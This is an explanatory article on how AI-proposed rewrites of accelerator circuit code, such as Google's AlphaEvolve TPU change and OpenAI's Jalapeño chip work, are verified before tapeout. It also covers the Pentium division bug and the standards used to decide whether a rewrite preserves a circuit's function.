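# AI-written changes to accelerator circuits: how they are checked before a chip is made

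## How chips are designed, and what an error costs

An AI accelerator is a chip that mainly multiplies and adds the large grids of numbers that make up neural networks. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which has run in the company's datacenters since 2015, is a well-known example. Engineers describe such a chip in code. AI systems have begun to propose changes to that code, and some of those changes are now in manufactured chips. A software company can quickly correct an error after release, but nobody can rewire a finished chip, so engineers have to confirm before manufacture that a change hasn't altered what the circuit does.

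Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, including program code, to continue a text or answer a request. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run a compiler or a circuit simulator, read the error messages and try again. Circuit descriptions are also text files, so coding agents can work on them.

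### From specification to silicon

A multiply-accumulate unit, or MAC, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Neural networks need it because each artificial neuron computes a weighted sum, multiplying each of its hundreds or thousands of inputs by a weight and adding up the products.

Work on such a unit starts with a specification, usually a document in ordinary language with some formulas. For a small MAC, it might require the circuit to multiply two signed 8-bit integers (whole numbers from −128 to 127) on every tick of the chip's clock and add the product to a 32-bit total, but to set the total to zero instead when the "clear" signal is on. A careful specification also covers edge cases, such as what should happen when the total no longer fits in 32 bits.

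A design engineer then writes the circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL). A register is a small memory that holds some bits from one clock tick to the next, and an RTL description consists of the registers and the logic that computes their next values. The most common language for it is Verilog, of which SystemVerilog is an extension. In Verilog the small MAC looks like this:

```verilog
module mac (
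  input  wire               clk,
  input  wire               clear,
  input  wire signed  [7:0] a,
  input  wire signed  [7:0] b,
  output reg  signed [31:0] acc
);
  wire signed [15:0] product = a * b;

  always @(posedge clk)
    if (clear) acc <= 0;
    else       acc <= acc + product;
endmodule
```

The first line names the circuit, and the next five list its connections to the outside: the clock, the clear signal, the two numbers and the total. The notation `[7:0]` means the eight bits numbered 7 down to 0. The line that begins with `wire signed [15:0]` describes a multiplier, which stores nothing and whose 16-bit output continuously follows its inputs. The `always` line introduces what happens at each rising edge of the clock. If `clear` is on, the register `acc` is set to zero; otherwise, the product is added to its old value. The parts described by these lines all operate at once,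 rather than one after another like instructions in a program.

The next step is synthesis, in which a program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and registers with the connections between them. The asterisk in `a * b` becomes a few hundred gates. In physical design, which follows, other programs place every gate on the chip, route the metal wires, and check that each signal arrives before the next clock tick. Along the way, engineers use equivalence checking, a proof that two versions of a circuit give the same outputs, to catch errors that the translations may have introduced. Once the design is approved, the company sends the finished geometry to the factory, a step called tapeout. The factory makes masks, patterned plates that it uses to print the chip layer by layer onto silicon wafers. The first chips, called first silicon, come back some months later. If they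 contain an error that nobody can work around, the company corrects the design and pays for a respin, a second manufacturing run with new masks.

### Why one bit matters

The first TPU had 65,536 MACs in a 256 by 256 grid, which Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) call the heart of the chip in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Weights enter the grid from the top and data from the left, and the sums collect in 32-bit accumulators below it. Each MAC does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, 700 million times a second, so the chip's peak rate is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second.

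A small improvement to a circuit is more worth an engineer's time when the chip repeats that circuit many times. The first TPU's matrix unit had 65,536 copies of the multiply-accumulate circuit (MAC), so removing one register bit from the MAC's design would remove 65,536 bits from the chip. The matrix unit took up a quarter of the chip's area and the control logic 2%, so making the MAC 1% smaller would save about 0.25% of the chip's area, while making the control logic 1% smaller would save 0.02%.

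Engineers evaluate a chip design by its power, performance and area (PPA). Power affects the electricity bill and how much cooling the chip needs. Performance is how much the circuit computes per second. Area largely determines how many chips fit on a wafer, and so what each chip costs. Number format affects all three. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are stored as a significand and an exponent, as in scientific notation.

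Synthesis programs optimize gates well, but they mostly keep the structure the engineer chose. To change the structure, an engineer does a manual rewrite, which is a new version of the RTL meant to do the same job with better PPA. A classic manual rewrite of the MAC reduces the delay caused by carries. When a person adds 1 to 99,999, the carry runs through every digit, and in a 32-bit binary adder a carry can likewise run through all 32 bits. A carry-save adder avoids this by keeping the sum digits and the carries in two separate registers and combining them only once, after the last product. The clock can then run faster, but each unit needs up to 32 more register bits.

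Another rewrite uses fewer bits for the product. The product of two signed 8-bit integers lies between −16,256 and 16,384, and a signed 15-bit number can hold −16,384 to 16,383. Fifteen bits are therefore enough for all of the 65,536 possible input pairs except one, −128 times −128. Dropping the sixteenth bit makes the circuit smaller, but the circuit then gives −16,384 instead of 16,384 for that pair. This is acceptable if the software never uses −128 as a weight, but otherwise the chip has a bug that a few thousand random tests would probably miss.

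Verification engineers are responsible for finding such cases. Design engineers write the RTL, while verification engineers read the same specification independently and write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and compare its outputs with the expected values. The roles are separate because a designer who has misread the specification would build the same misreading into the tests. In practice, though, designers report spending about half their time on verification tasks, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, which also puts the ratio of verification to design engineers at around five to one for processors. Debugging takes up nearly half of the verification effort.

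Verification engineers also use AI. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports the 2026 results of a regular industry survey that Siemens, which sells chip-design software, runs with the Wilson Research Group. Of the 604 participants, 82.8% used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work. They mainly used it to debug, write tests and analyze how much of a design the tests had covered.

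### How often first silicon works

The same survey is the usual source for how often a chip works the first time. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024, and that the overwhelming majority went through several manufacturing rounds before production. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the rate was historically about 30% and then 24% in the edition before 2024.

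The fall is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve some caution. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) counted 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips whose logic is fixed at manufacture. The rest worked on FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure afterward. Five percent of 320 is 16 people. Projects for processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest designs, were strongly represented. Siemens also switched in 2024 from recruiting through industry mailing lists to using a commercial sample provider, and Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparisons between results from before and after the switch. The 14.4% and 5% figures are therefore more comparable with each other than with the 30% figure, which predates it.

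Not every respin comes from a mistake in the logic. For the 2022 edition, SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* ranked logical and functional flaws first among the causes, followed by analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. A chip can also fail even if every block is correct. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* attributes much of the newer risk to interactions between hardware, firmware and workloads, which may appear only when the real chip runs real software. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster wrote that the decline in first-silicon success has been especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including cloud companies. Many AI accelerators come from such companies.

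The cost of a respin is harder to establish because factories do not publish their mask prices. Estimates circulating in the industry put a full mask set for the most advanced processes in the tens of millions of dollars. A fault that engineers can fix by changing only the upper layers of wiring costs less, because they need only some new masks. The delay can do more harm than the expense. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced factory, and before that the team has to find the cause, correct it and repeat its checks, so a full respin could plausibly take half a year. Google designed, verified, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, so a six-month delay would have lengthened the project by 40%.

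### The Pentium division bug

If a company finds an error before it ships the chip, it pays for a respin. The best-known arithmetic error in a chip was found after customers had the chips.

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a new division circuit. Its predecessor used long division, which produced one binary digit of the quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium used a method called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, which produces two. At each step, the circuit selects a quotient digit *q* from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It then computes the next remainder as 4(*p* − *qd*), where *p* is the current partial remainder (what is left of the dividend) and *d* is the divisor. If a digit is slightly too large, a later negative digit can correct it. The choice of *q* therefore does not have to be exact, so the circuit can read it from a lookup table using only the leading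 bits of *p* and *d*.

The method works as long as *p*/*d* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. At the upper limit, the correct digit is 2, which makes the next ratio 4 × (8/3 − 2) = 8/3, still within range. If the table supplies 0 instead, the next ratio is 4 × (8/3 − 0) = 32/3, and no later digit can bring it back within range.

The table had 2,048 entries, and the designers filled those they thought unreachable with 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an examination of the chip's transistors under a microscope, identified 16 entries that held 0 and should have held 2. According to this analysis, one of the boundaries between the table's regions was in the wrong place. The Pentium kept its partial remainder in carry-save form, as two numbers, and to save time it added only their top seven bits before consulting the table, so the lookup could land one row too low. The designers had to lower some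 of the boundaries by one row to allow for this, but they also lowered the top boundary of the region for 2, which should have stayed where it was.

Eleven of the 16 entries did no harm because other choices in the table happened to keep every division from reaching them. A division could reach the other five only after several unlucky carries in a row, which happened in about one of every nine billion random divisions. Most of the resulting errors were in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, but some were much larger. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) gives the example of 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, which the Pentium got wrong by about one part in 16,000. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor should return the dividend, but on a faulty Pentium the result was 256 too small.

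Intel's testers found the problem in mid-1994, and the company quietly corrected the design for later chips. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed wrong reciprocals in a computation about prime numbers. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, and he wrote to colleagues and computer magazines. The trade press reported the flaw on November 7 and CNN on November 22. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy, which angered many others, and on December 12 IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. On December 20 Intel (1994) announced that it would replace the processor of any owner who asked. Intel's *1994* annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and written-off stock.

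How much the bug mattered to users depends on which numbers they are assumed to divide. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once every few days. Pratt showed that the same chip could produce both estimates because the faulty pairs of numbers are not spread evenly. When he subtracted one millionth from small whole numbers and divided the results by one another, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. Such inputs are contrived, and Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual work, so Intel's view of the practical harm was probably more accurate. Still, testing a chip on random inputs can misjudge its error rate in real programs, whose inputs are not random.

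Pratt also explained why a thorough test plan could miss the bug. Testers commonly aim to exercise every part of a circuit that any input can reach. The designers thought the missing entries were out of reach, so nobody would have written a test for them. The Pentium also had a circuit that computed a checksum of the lookup table to detect manufacturing faults, but the faulty table passed this check because it held the values Intel had intended.

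Accounts of the cause differ. Intel blamed a script that left out some entries when it copied the table into the circuit, but the pattern of the missing entries fits a mathematical mistake better than a copying error. Robert Colwell, the chief architect of a later Intel processor, gave an account closer to the subject of AI rewrites. He said that managers wanted a smaller circuit, so engineers shrank the table late in the project, and that testers trusted the engineers' faulty hand-written proof that the change was safe. *Intel's $475 million error* gives good reasons to doubt this version. Colwell said the table came from the previous processor, which had no such table, and the faulty circuit still contained eight unused rows that engineers could have deleted to save space. Intel's correction did save space. It put 2 into all the unused entries at the top of the table, which removed the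 jagged boundary and reduced the circuit from 112 rows to 74.

The episode made proofs about arithmetic urgent, though Intel had been funding academic research on hardware proofs since 1990, according to *Chips with Confidence*, a set of slides on the company's methods. Before 1994, many theorem provers, the programs that construct or check mathematical proofs, could not even handle negative numbers, according to a memoir of the computer scientist Mike Gordon, *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948 -- 22 August 2017* (2018). *Proof Engineering in the Large* describes Intel's machine-checked proofs of the Pentium 4's floating-point divider, which combined theorem proving under human guidance with fully automatic checks of the low-level steps. *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback* (2011) reports that Intel's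 competitor AMD had been formally verifying floating-point hardware for more than 15 years. Proof worked so well on the arithmetic units of Intel's Core i7 that the company largely stopped using conventional simulation tests for them, according to *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit, Jan 25--26, 2017, Washington, DC* (2017).

Software developers have been slower to adopt proof than hardware designers. Harrison (2007), in *Floating-Point Verification*, gives three reasons: hardware is more modular than most software, its proofs are easier to automate, and its errors often can't be patched. Arithmetic circuits have a further advantage over the rest of a chip because the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point numbers fixes the correct result of a division down to the last bit, so engineers already know exactly what they have to prove about a divider.

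## AI-written changes that have reached accelerator chips

Most known AI contributions to accelerators are in arithmetic circuits, the part of a chip where engineers can state most precisely what they have to prove. Academic groups and software vendors have built systems that rewrite circuits, but the clearest public accounts of AI-written changes to specific accelerators come from Google and OpenAI.

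### The propose-and-score loop

Google's system is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, introduced in May 2025. It starts from a program that already works and improves it over many rounds of edits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a seed program and marks the parts that the system may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a function that takes a candidate program and returns one or more scores.
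2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other earlier candidates as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent and gives the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the resulting child program.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

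In the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. The evaluator can run quick tests first and save the slow ones for candidates that pass. This is useful for circuits, because a good estimate of area or power requires a synthesis run. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate because it needs only thousands of language-model replies, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions.

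The database keeps a variety of candidates as well as the highest-scoring ones, because a mediocre candidate may lead to a good one. For example, a search that kept only the smallest circuits would discard a carry-save adder for its extra register bits before a later edit could take advantage of the faster clock. Novikov and colleagues tested the database on two mathematical problems by comparing the full system with a version that gave the model the same seed program every time. The full system scored better with the same amount of computing. They did not run this comparison on circuits.

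They also argue that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid a language model's incorrect suggestions, but this holds only for errors the evaluator can detect. Suppose an engineer ran the loop on the small MAC with 8-bit inputs, using an evaluator that rejects any circuit that fails one of 5,000 random tests and scores the rest by how small they are. The version with the 15-bit product is wrong for one input pair in 65,536, so it passes all the tests with probability (1 − 1/65,536)^5,000, or about 93%. The evaluator would then rank the faulty circuit above the correct one, and later candidates based on it would inherit the fault. If the evaluator used the same 5,000 pairs in every round, later rounds would not detect the fault either. A human designer might occasionally make this mistake, but a search that tries thousands of edits and rewards every saved bit is quite likely to make it.

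### Bits removed from a TPU circuit

Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code of an important arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit to reduce the circuit's area and power while preserving its core functionality. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers validated the change for correctness, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU. The paper describes this as the first direct contribution of Gemini, Google's family of language models, to the TPU's arithmetic circuits. It does not give the number of bits removed, the area saved or the TPU generation.

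Synthesis tools independently caught the same improvement later in the design flow, according to the paper. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), leaves out this qualification.

This makes the case stronger evidence of safety but weaker evidence of usefulness. A synthesis tool deletes logic only when its analysis indicates that the outputs will stay the same. It would not delete the sixteenth bit of the small MAC's product, for instance, because one pair of inputs needs it. The bits that AlphaEvolve removed were therefore probably redundant in a strict sense, a conclusion reached by two independent routes. But if the synthesis tools would have removed them anyway, the finished chip is probably about as small as it would have been without AlphaEvolve. The remaining benefit is to the source code. Novikov and colleagues point out that the optimization comes earlier in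 the design flow and that engineers can read it because it is in Verilog.

Both the AlphaEvolve paper and Google's announcement of the TPU change mention "robust verification methods" that a proposal must pass, but neither names them. The paper gives more detail about the checks on a software change, in which AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for attention, the central computation in most language models, and made one part of it 32% faster. Google's team compared every proposed edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. A similar process would suit a circuit well, with quick tests on each proposal and a full confirmation at the end. Google may have checked the TPU change this way, but it has not said so.

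Two other projects in the paper avoided most of the problem by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. In one, it rewrote the rule for ranking machines that Google's scheduler had already found able to run a computing job. In the other, it chose how to divide a matrix multiplication into smaller blocks without changing the mathematical operation. A bad proposal in either project would mainly waste time or capacity, whereas an edit to a multiplier can change the result of the multiplication.

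### A "counterintuitive" circuit

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for optimizing the next generation of TPUs. In the same post, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs.

Google has not said whether Dean's remark refers to the 2025 change or a later one. It could be a more enthusiastic description of the 2025 change, since both statements concern a low-level circuit intended for a future TPU. But a later change seems more likely, because "counterintuitive" is an odd word for a simple removal of bits that ordinary synthesis tools also found, and Google says it has used AlphaEvolve regularly since then.

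If it is a later change, the missing details matter more. Unnecessary bits are fairly easy to explain to a reviewer, but when a design surprises experienced engineers, they can't easily tell by reading it whether it is correct. They would have to rely more on tests and proofs, and the 2026 post describes neither.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, an accelerator for inference (running trained models). OpenAI designed the architecture and logic, and the semiconductor company Broadcom did the physical design.

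For much of the logic, OpenAI used XLS, an open-source toolchain that originated at Google. Engineers write the circuit in C++ or in DSLX, a language that resembles the programming language Rust, and XLS translates it into Verilog. In DSLX, the arithmetic of the small MAC fits on one line:

```
fn mac(acc: s32, a: s8, b: s8) -> s32 { acc + (a as s32) * (b as s32) }
```

This code doesn't specify a clock or registers. The tool decides where to put the registers, given targets such as the clock speed. Chris Leary, one of the chip's engineers, explained that AI models were better at work that resembled software, according to *OpenAIが自前LLMでチップ設計を回した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The added translation step can also introduce errors, and a check on the DSLX code alone would miss a mistake that XLS made while producing the Verilog.

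Early in the project, the team used models such as o3. Toward the end, it had predecessors of GPT-6 Astra, which could work on Verilog directly. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, said the company also used models fine-tuned for chip design but gave no details. He added that engineers still made the final decisions.

OpenAI presented the results in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live account of the talk, reported that major changes continued up to the day of the RTL freeze, after which designers normally change the RTL only to correct errors. It also reported improvements over a human baseline, including a 56% gain on a BF16 multiplier and a 10% reduction in the area of a matrix unit. BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point format common in neural networks.

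It is unclear what the 56% measures. ServeTheHome calls it a PPA win, which could refer to power, performance, area or some combination. OpenAI later published a longer account of the circuit work, on November 18, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) reported its figures. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Engineers sometimes compare circuits by multiplying area by delay. Here the product is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 of the original, a reduction of 57.5%, which is close to 56%. The match may be a coincidence, because 凤凰网 does not give the multiplier's number format, but a figure of this size could arise without the multiplier being anywhere near 56% smaller.

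OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the whole vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by about 10% in the whole matrix unit. Standard cells are the ready-made gates and registers from which synthesis tools build a circuit, so this measure leaves out large memories. The percentage reduction for the whole chip is smaller because each unit takes up only part of it.

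Three months earlier, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, had reported the same 10% for the matrix unit but only 8% for the vector unit. The two vector figures may come from different measurements. Shan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not clarified its assumptions about manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, which affect how large a circuit must be to reach a given speed. They also wrote that the AI-assisted blocks had better timing and power than the initial blocks. Jalapeño was a new design, so its initial blocks had not gone through years of tuning, and a second attempt without AI might have achieved some of the savings.

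OpenAI's work with the chipmaker AMD started from mature designs, which makes it a harder test in this respect. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's models rewrote SystemVerilog code for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, a type of chip widely used as an AI accelerator. The best results improved PPA by 14%. OpenAI says the project made about a year's normal progress in under five months. AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. AMD would bear the cost of a faulty chip, so its decision to manufacture is stronger evidence than a percentage from OpenAI.

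### Optimizing until the deadline

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's method before the chip was finished, in the October 13, 2025 podcast episode in which OpenAI (2025) announced its partnership with Broadcom. He said the team got "massive area reductions" by taking components that people had already optimized, applying a large amount of computing power, and letting the model come up with its own optimizations.

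Brockman did not think the models had found anything that human designers could not have. He said that when OpenAI's experts later looked at an optimization, they usually recognized it as something already on their list, but it was perhaps twenty items down and they would have needed another month to reach it.

As a deadline with Broadcom approached, the team chose to keep running the models until the deadline and examine the optimizations afterward, rather than stop to examine them first. Brockman did not say what the deadline was, but it may have been the RTL freeze, which would fit the report of major changes up to the day of the freeze.

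OpenAI may still have screened every candidate circuit with automatic tests, and Brockman did describe experts looking at the results. But the team evidently didn't require an engineer to understand one optimization before the search moved on to the next. Changes could therefore pile up unread, and reviewers would have faced them all at once, close to a deadline. A proof that each new circuit matches the old one would then be especially valuable, because the team could rely on much of the testing already done on the old one. Brockman did not say whether OpenAI had such proofs.

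### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño in June and reported that the chip had gone from initial design to tapeout in nine months. It said it believed this was the fastest development cycle for an advanced high-performance chip of this kind. Shan and colleagues put the tapeout in November 2025 but count about 16 months, starting in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team.

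The two numbers are compatible because they are measured from different starting points. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI said at Hot Chips that the nine months began with the first RTL, which would put the start around February 2025. By then the team had spent months on the architecture. In the October 2025 podcast, Brockman gave a still longer figure, saying the project had been going for about 18 months.

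Any comparison with other chips depends on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time for designing such a chip from scratch at one and a half to two years. Nine months is far shorter than that, but 16 months is only slightly shorter. The endpoint also matters. Google's 15 months for the first TPU included manufacture and deployment. OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño, a far more complex chip, by the end of 2026, some 22 months after the first RTL. The summary at the top of OpenAI's June announcement describes the nine months as running "from design to production", which is misleading because the chip was still in production qualification in August, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the early output in late 2027.

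Nobody outside the project can tell how much AI sped it up. OpenAI credits its models with accelerating parts of the work, along with Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses a lot of existing logic across its customers' chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI shortened the design, measurement and verification loops, but does not estimate how long the project would have taken without AI.

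### What the companies have disclosed about their checks

Unlike the TPU cases, Jalapeño has public results from finished chips. The first version, A0, ran three large language models in OpenAI's laboratory. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests there, confirmed that the models scored about as well on a set of grade-school mathematics problems as they did on Nvidia's chips. A multiplier that was often wrong would probably have lowered those scores, but one that failed only on a few rare inputs, as the Pentium's divider did, probably would not have.

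A second version, B0, was already in the factory in August. Shan and colleagues report that it improves performance per watt by roughly 25% and makes it easier to trace what the chip is doing. They do not mention whether it also corrects logic errors, so it is hard to say whether A0 counts as a first-silicon success.

The table sets Google's announcements beside what OpenAI had disclosed by the end of August 2026.

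| Change | Disclosed about the checks | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Bits removed from a TPU circuit (2025) | TPU designers validated the change; it had to pass "robust verification methods"; synthesis tools found the same saving | The methods, and whether a proof covered every input |
| "Counterintuitive" TPU circuit (2026) | Nothing beyond its inclusion in the chip | The circuit, the reviewers and the methods |
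| Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits | Experts looked at optimizations afterward; AI shortened verification loops; the first chips ran complete models | Whether OpenAI proved the rewrites equivalent, and how it checked the translation from XLS |

In all three cases, the company did not say how many proposals failed its checks. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the checks stopped hundreds of faulty circuits or hardly any. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, so the best evidence on how often AI rewrites go wrong comes from academic experiments.

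## Stating what a rewrite must preserve

Before engineers can test or prove that a rewritten circuit computes the same function as the old one, they have to decide what "the same function" means. Google DeepMind required AlphaEvolve's TPU change to maintain "functional correctness", which could mean several things. For example, OpenAI's redesigned multiplier finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. Its products may all be right, but logic built to read each product after two cycles would read the wrong one.

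Engineers compare a rewrite with a reference design, a version of the circuit they already trust. The table lists common standards for the comparison, roughly from strictest to loosest.

| What the rewrite must do | Example of a rewrite that meets it |
|---|---|
| Give the same outputs on every clock cycle | A smaller adder that gives the same sums |
| Give the same outputs after a fixed delay | A multiplier with an extra register halfway through, so that the clock can run faster |
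| Give the same outputs whenever a "valid" signal is on | A carry-save accumulator that combines its two registers only after the last product |
| Give the same outputs for all inputs that meet a stated condition | A 15-bit product in the small MAC, if no weight is −128 |
| Give outputs within a stated distance of the reference | A circuit that adds floating-point numbers in a different order |

The order is only rough because engineers can combine a condition on the inputs with any of the other standards.

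### When the outputs have to match

The usual standard for small arithmetic circuits is that the rewrite's outputs match the original's on every cycle. If they do, nothing else on the chip can be affected, and engineers can keep their existing tests and software. *ROVER* (2024) describes a tool that follows this standard while optimizing RTL through verified rewriting steps, and notes that RTL optimization typically produces bit-identical circuits.

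The standard applies only to outputs, so a rewrite can change a circuit's internal behavior. Clock gating, for instance, saves power by stopping the clock to registers that don't need to change. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), language-model agents add clock gating, and a tool checks each version for sequential equivalence with the original. Two versions are sequentially equivalent if they produce the same outputs over time, even where their registers differ.

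Allowing a fixed delay permits pipelining, in which extra registers split a long computation over several clock ticks. If the delay is *L* ticks, the rewrite's output at time *t* + *L* must equal the reference's output at time *t*. The rest of the chip then has to accommodate the delay, which is not always possible. Suppose an engineer replaces the adder in the small MAC with a pipelined one that takes an extra tick. The adder passes a fixed-delay check on its own, since every sum is correct but one tick late. But the MAC adds a new product every tick, so it would add each product to the total from two ticks before and end up with two separate sums, one of the odd-numbered products and one of the even-numbered ones.

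It also matters who chooses the delay. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) describes a check in which the user states *L* in advance. For pipelined designs, *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that tune chip designs, simulates the old and new versions on the same inputs and passes the new one if the outputs match at any fixed offset of up to 16 cycles. That tolerance is reasonable for a benchmark, which shouldn't penalize an agent for a sensible pipeline, but it would be too loose for a real chip, where the surrounding logic may work with only one of those offsets.

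Many circuits have a one-bit valid signal that is on when the data output holds a finished result. Engineers comparing a rewrite with the original can ignore the data at other times, but they must also compare the valid signals. Otherwise a rewrite that never turned its valid signal on would pass. In the simplest version of this standard, the two valid signals have to match on every cycle.

A looser version requires the same results in the same order but lets them arrive at different times. *Theory of Latency-Insensitive Design* (Carloni, McMillan and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2001) calls this latency equivalence. The aim was to let engineers add registers to long wires late in a project, when the layout shows that a signal needs more than one tick to cross the chip. The paper proves that this is safe if every module can wait for its data. Replacing each module with a latency-equivalent one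 that can wait leaves the whole system latency equivalent to the original. The proof doesn't cover modules that rely on data arriving at a particular tick.

### Conditions and tolerances

Some rewrites are correct only for certain inputs. *Automating Constraint-Aware Datapath Optimization using E-Graphs* (Coward, Constantinides and Drane, 2023) defines two expressions as congruent under a condition *c* if they give the same value for every input that satisfies *c*. Engineers call such a condition a constraint. In one example, *x* and *y* are unsigned 8-bit numbers and *x* is at least 128. Their 9-bit sum then has at most one leading zero, so a circuit that counts the leading zeros only has to check the top bit.

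Sometimes the circuit itself guarantees the condition. Coward and colleagues wrote a tool that splits a floating-point subtraction into two branches, depending on whether the exponents are close together. The tool can rule out many values within each branch, which let it replace one 42-bit subtractor with two 12-bit ones. The whole circuit still gives the same results for all the inputs it was designed to handle, because it selects the correct branch for each input.

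A circuit can also guarantee a condition by limiting the states its registers can reach. In a one-hot encoding, exactly one of a group of registers holds a 1 at any time, so a group of three reaches only three of its eight combinations of values. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that turn gate-level netlists back into readable RTL. Their checker normally allows any combination of register values, but it uses sequential equivalence when a rewrite is correct only for the reachable combinations.

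A condition such as "no weight is −128" is riskier, because nothing in the circuit makes it true.

Tolerances are common in floating-point arithmetic, where each addition is rounded, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last few bits. They also give hardware companies some freedom. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers its software for running models on phones and other devices, allows for hardware that is not bit-exact. Google provides tests with tolerances for each operation, gathered from several models, but warns that it cannot give hard guarantees because of the nature of machine learning.

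Errors within the tolerance can add up over an automated search. If each new circuit may differ from its parent by up to 0.001, the tenth generation may differ from the original by up to 0.01. The evaluator therefore has to compare every candidate with the original reference.

Google avoided the need for a tolerance in its second TPU. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that the team gave the multipliers 16-bit BF16 inputs, kept every bit of each product and added the products in 32-bit floating point. This saved multiplier hardware and gave results identical to Google's existing software, so engineers could train a model on different kinds of processor and get the same results. Jouppi also warns that "one mistake in a billion can make the news", referring to the accuracy of low-precision formats in general.

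### Unknown values and don't-cares

Besides 0 and 1, a bit in Verilog can have the value X. *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003), a paper from the processor company Arm, explains that X has two meanings. In simulation, it means the value is unknown. For example, the total in the small MAC is X until the first tick with "clear" on, because the code gives the register no starting value. In synthesis, an X that an engineer assigns to a signal means "don't care", so the tool may choose 0 or 1, whichever makes the circuit smaller.

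Don't-cares can save a lot of logic. The unused entries in the Pentium's division table were don't-cares, so Intel's correction could also make the table smaller.

A rewrite may use a don't-care in the same way. If the reference leaves a value open, the rewrite may give either 0 or 1. But the rewrite may not leave open a value that the reference fixes. If the reference gives 0 and the rewrite gives X, synthesis could later turn that X into a 1. Under Turpin's rule, a replacement design may have only the same don't-cares as the original, or fewer.

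YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* describes how EQY, an open-source equivalence checker, applies this rule. An X in the reference matches any value in the rewrite, while an X in the rewrite stands for every possible value, all of which must match the reference. This kind of equivalence works in only one direction, so a rewrite can be a safe replacement for the reference even though the reverse may not be true.

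*RTLREX* (2026), which uses a language model to reconstruct high-level RTL, rejects any candidate with unknown or undriven outputs. A strict rule like this makes sense for AI-written circuits because a search that rewards small area would also reward adding don't-cares.

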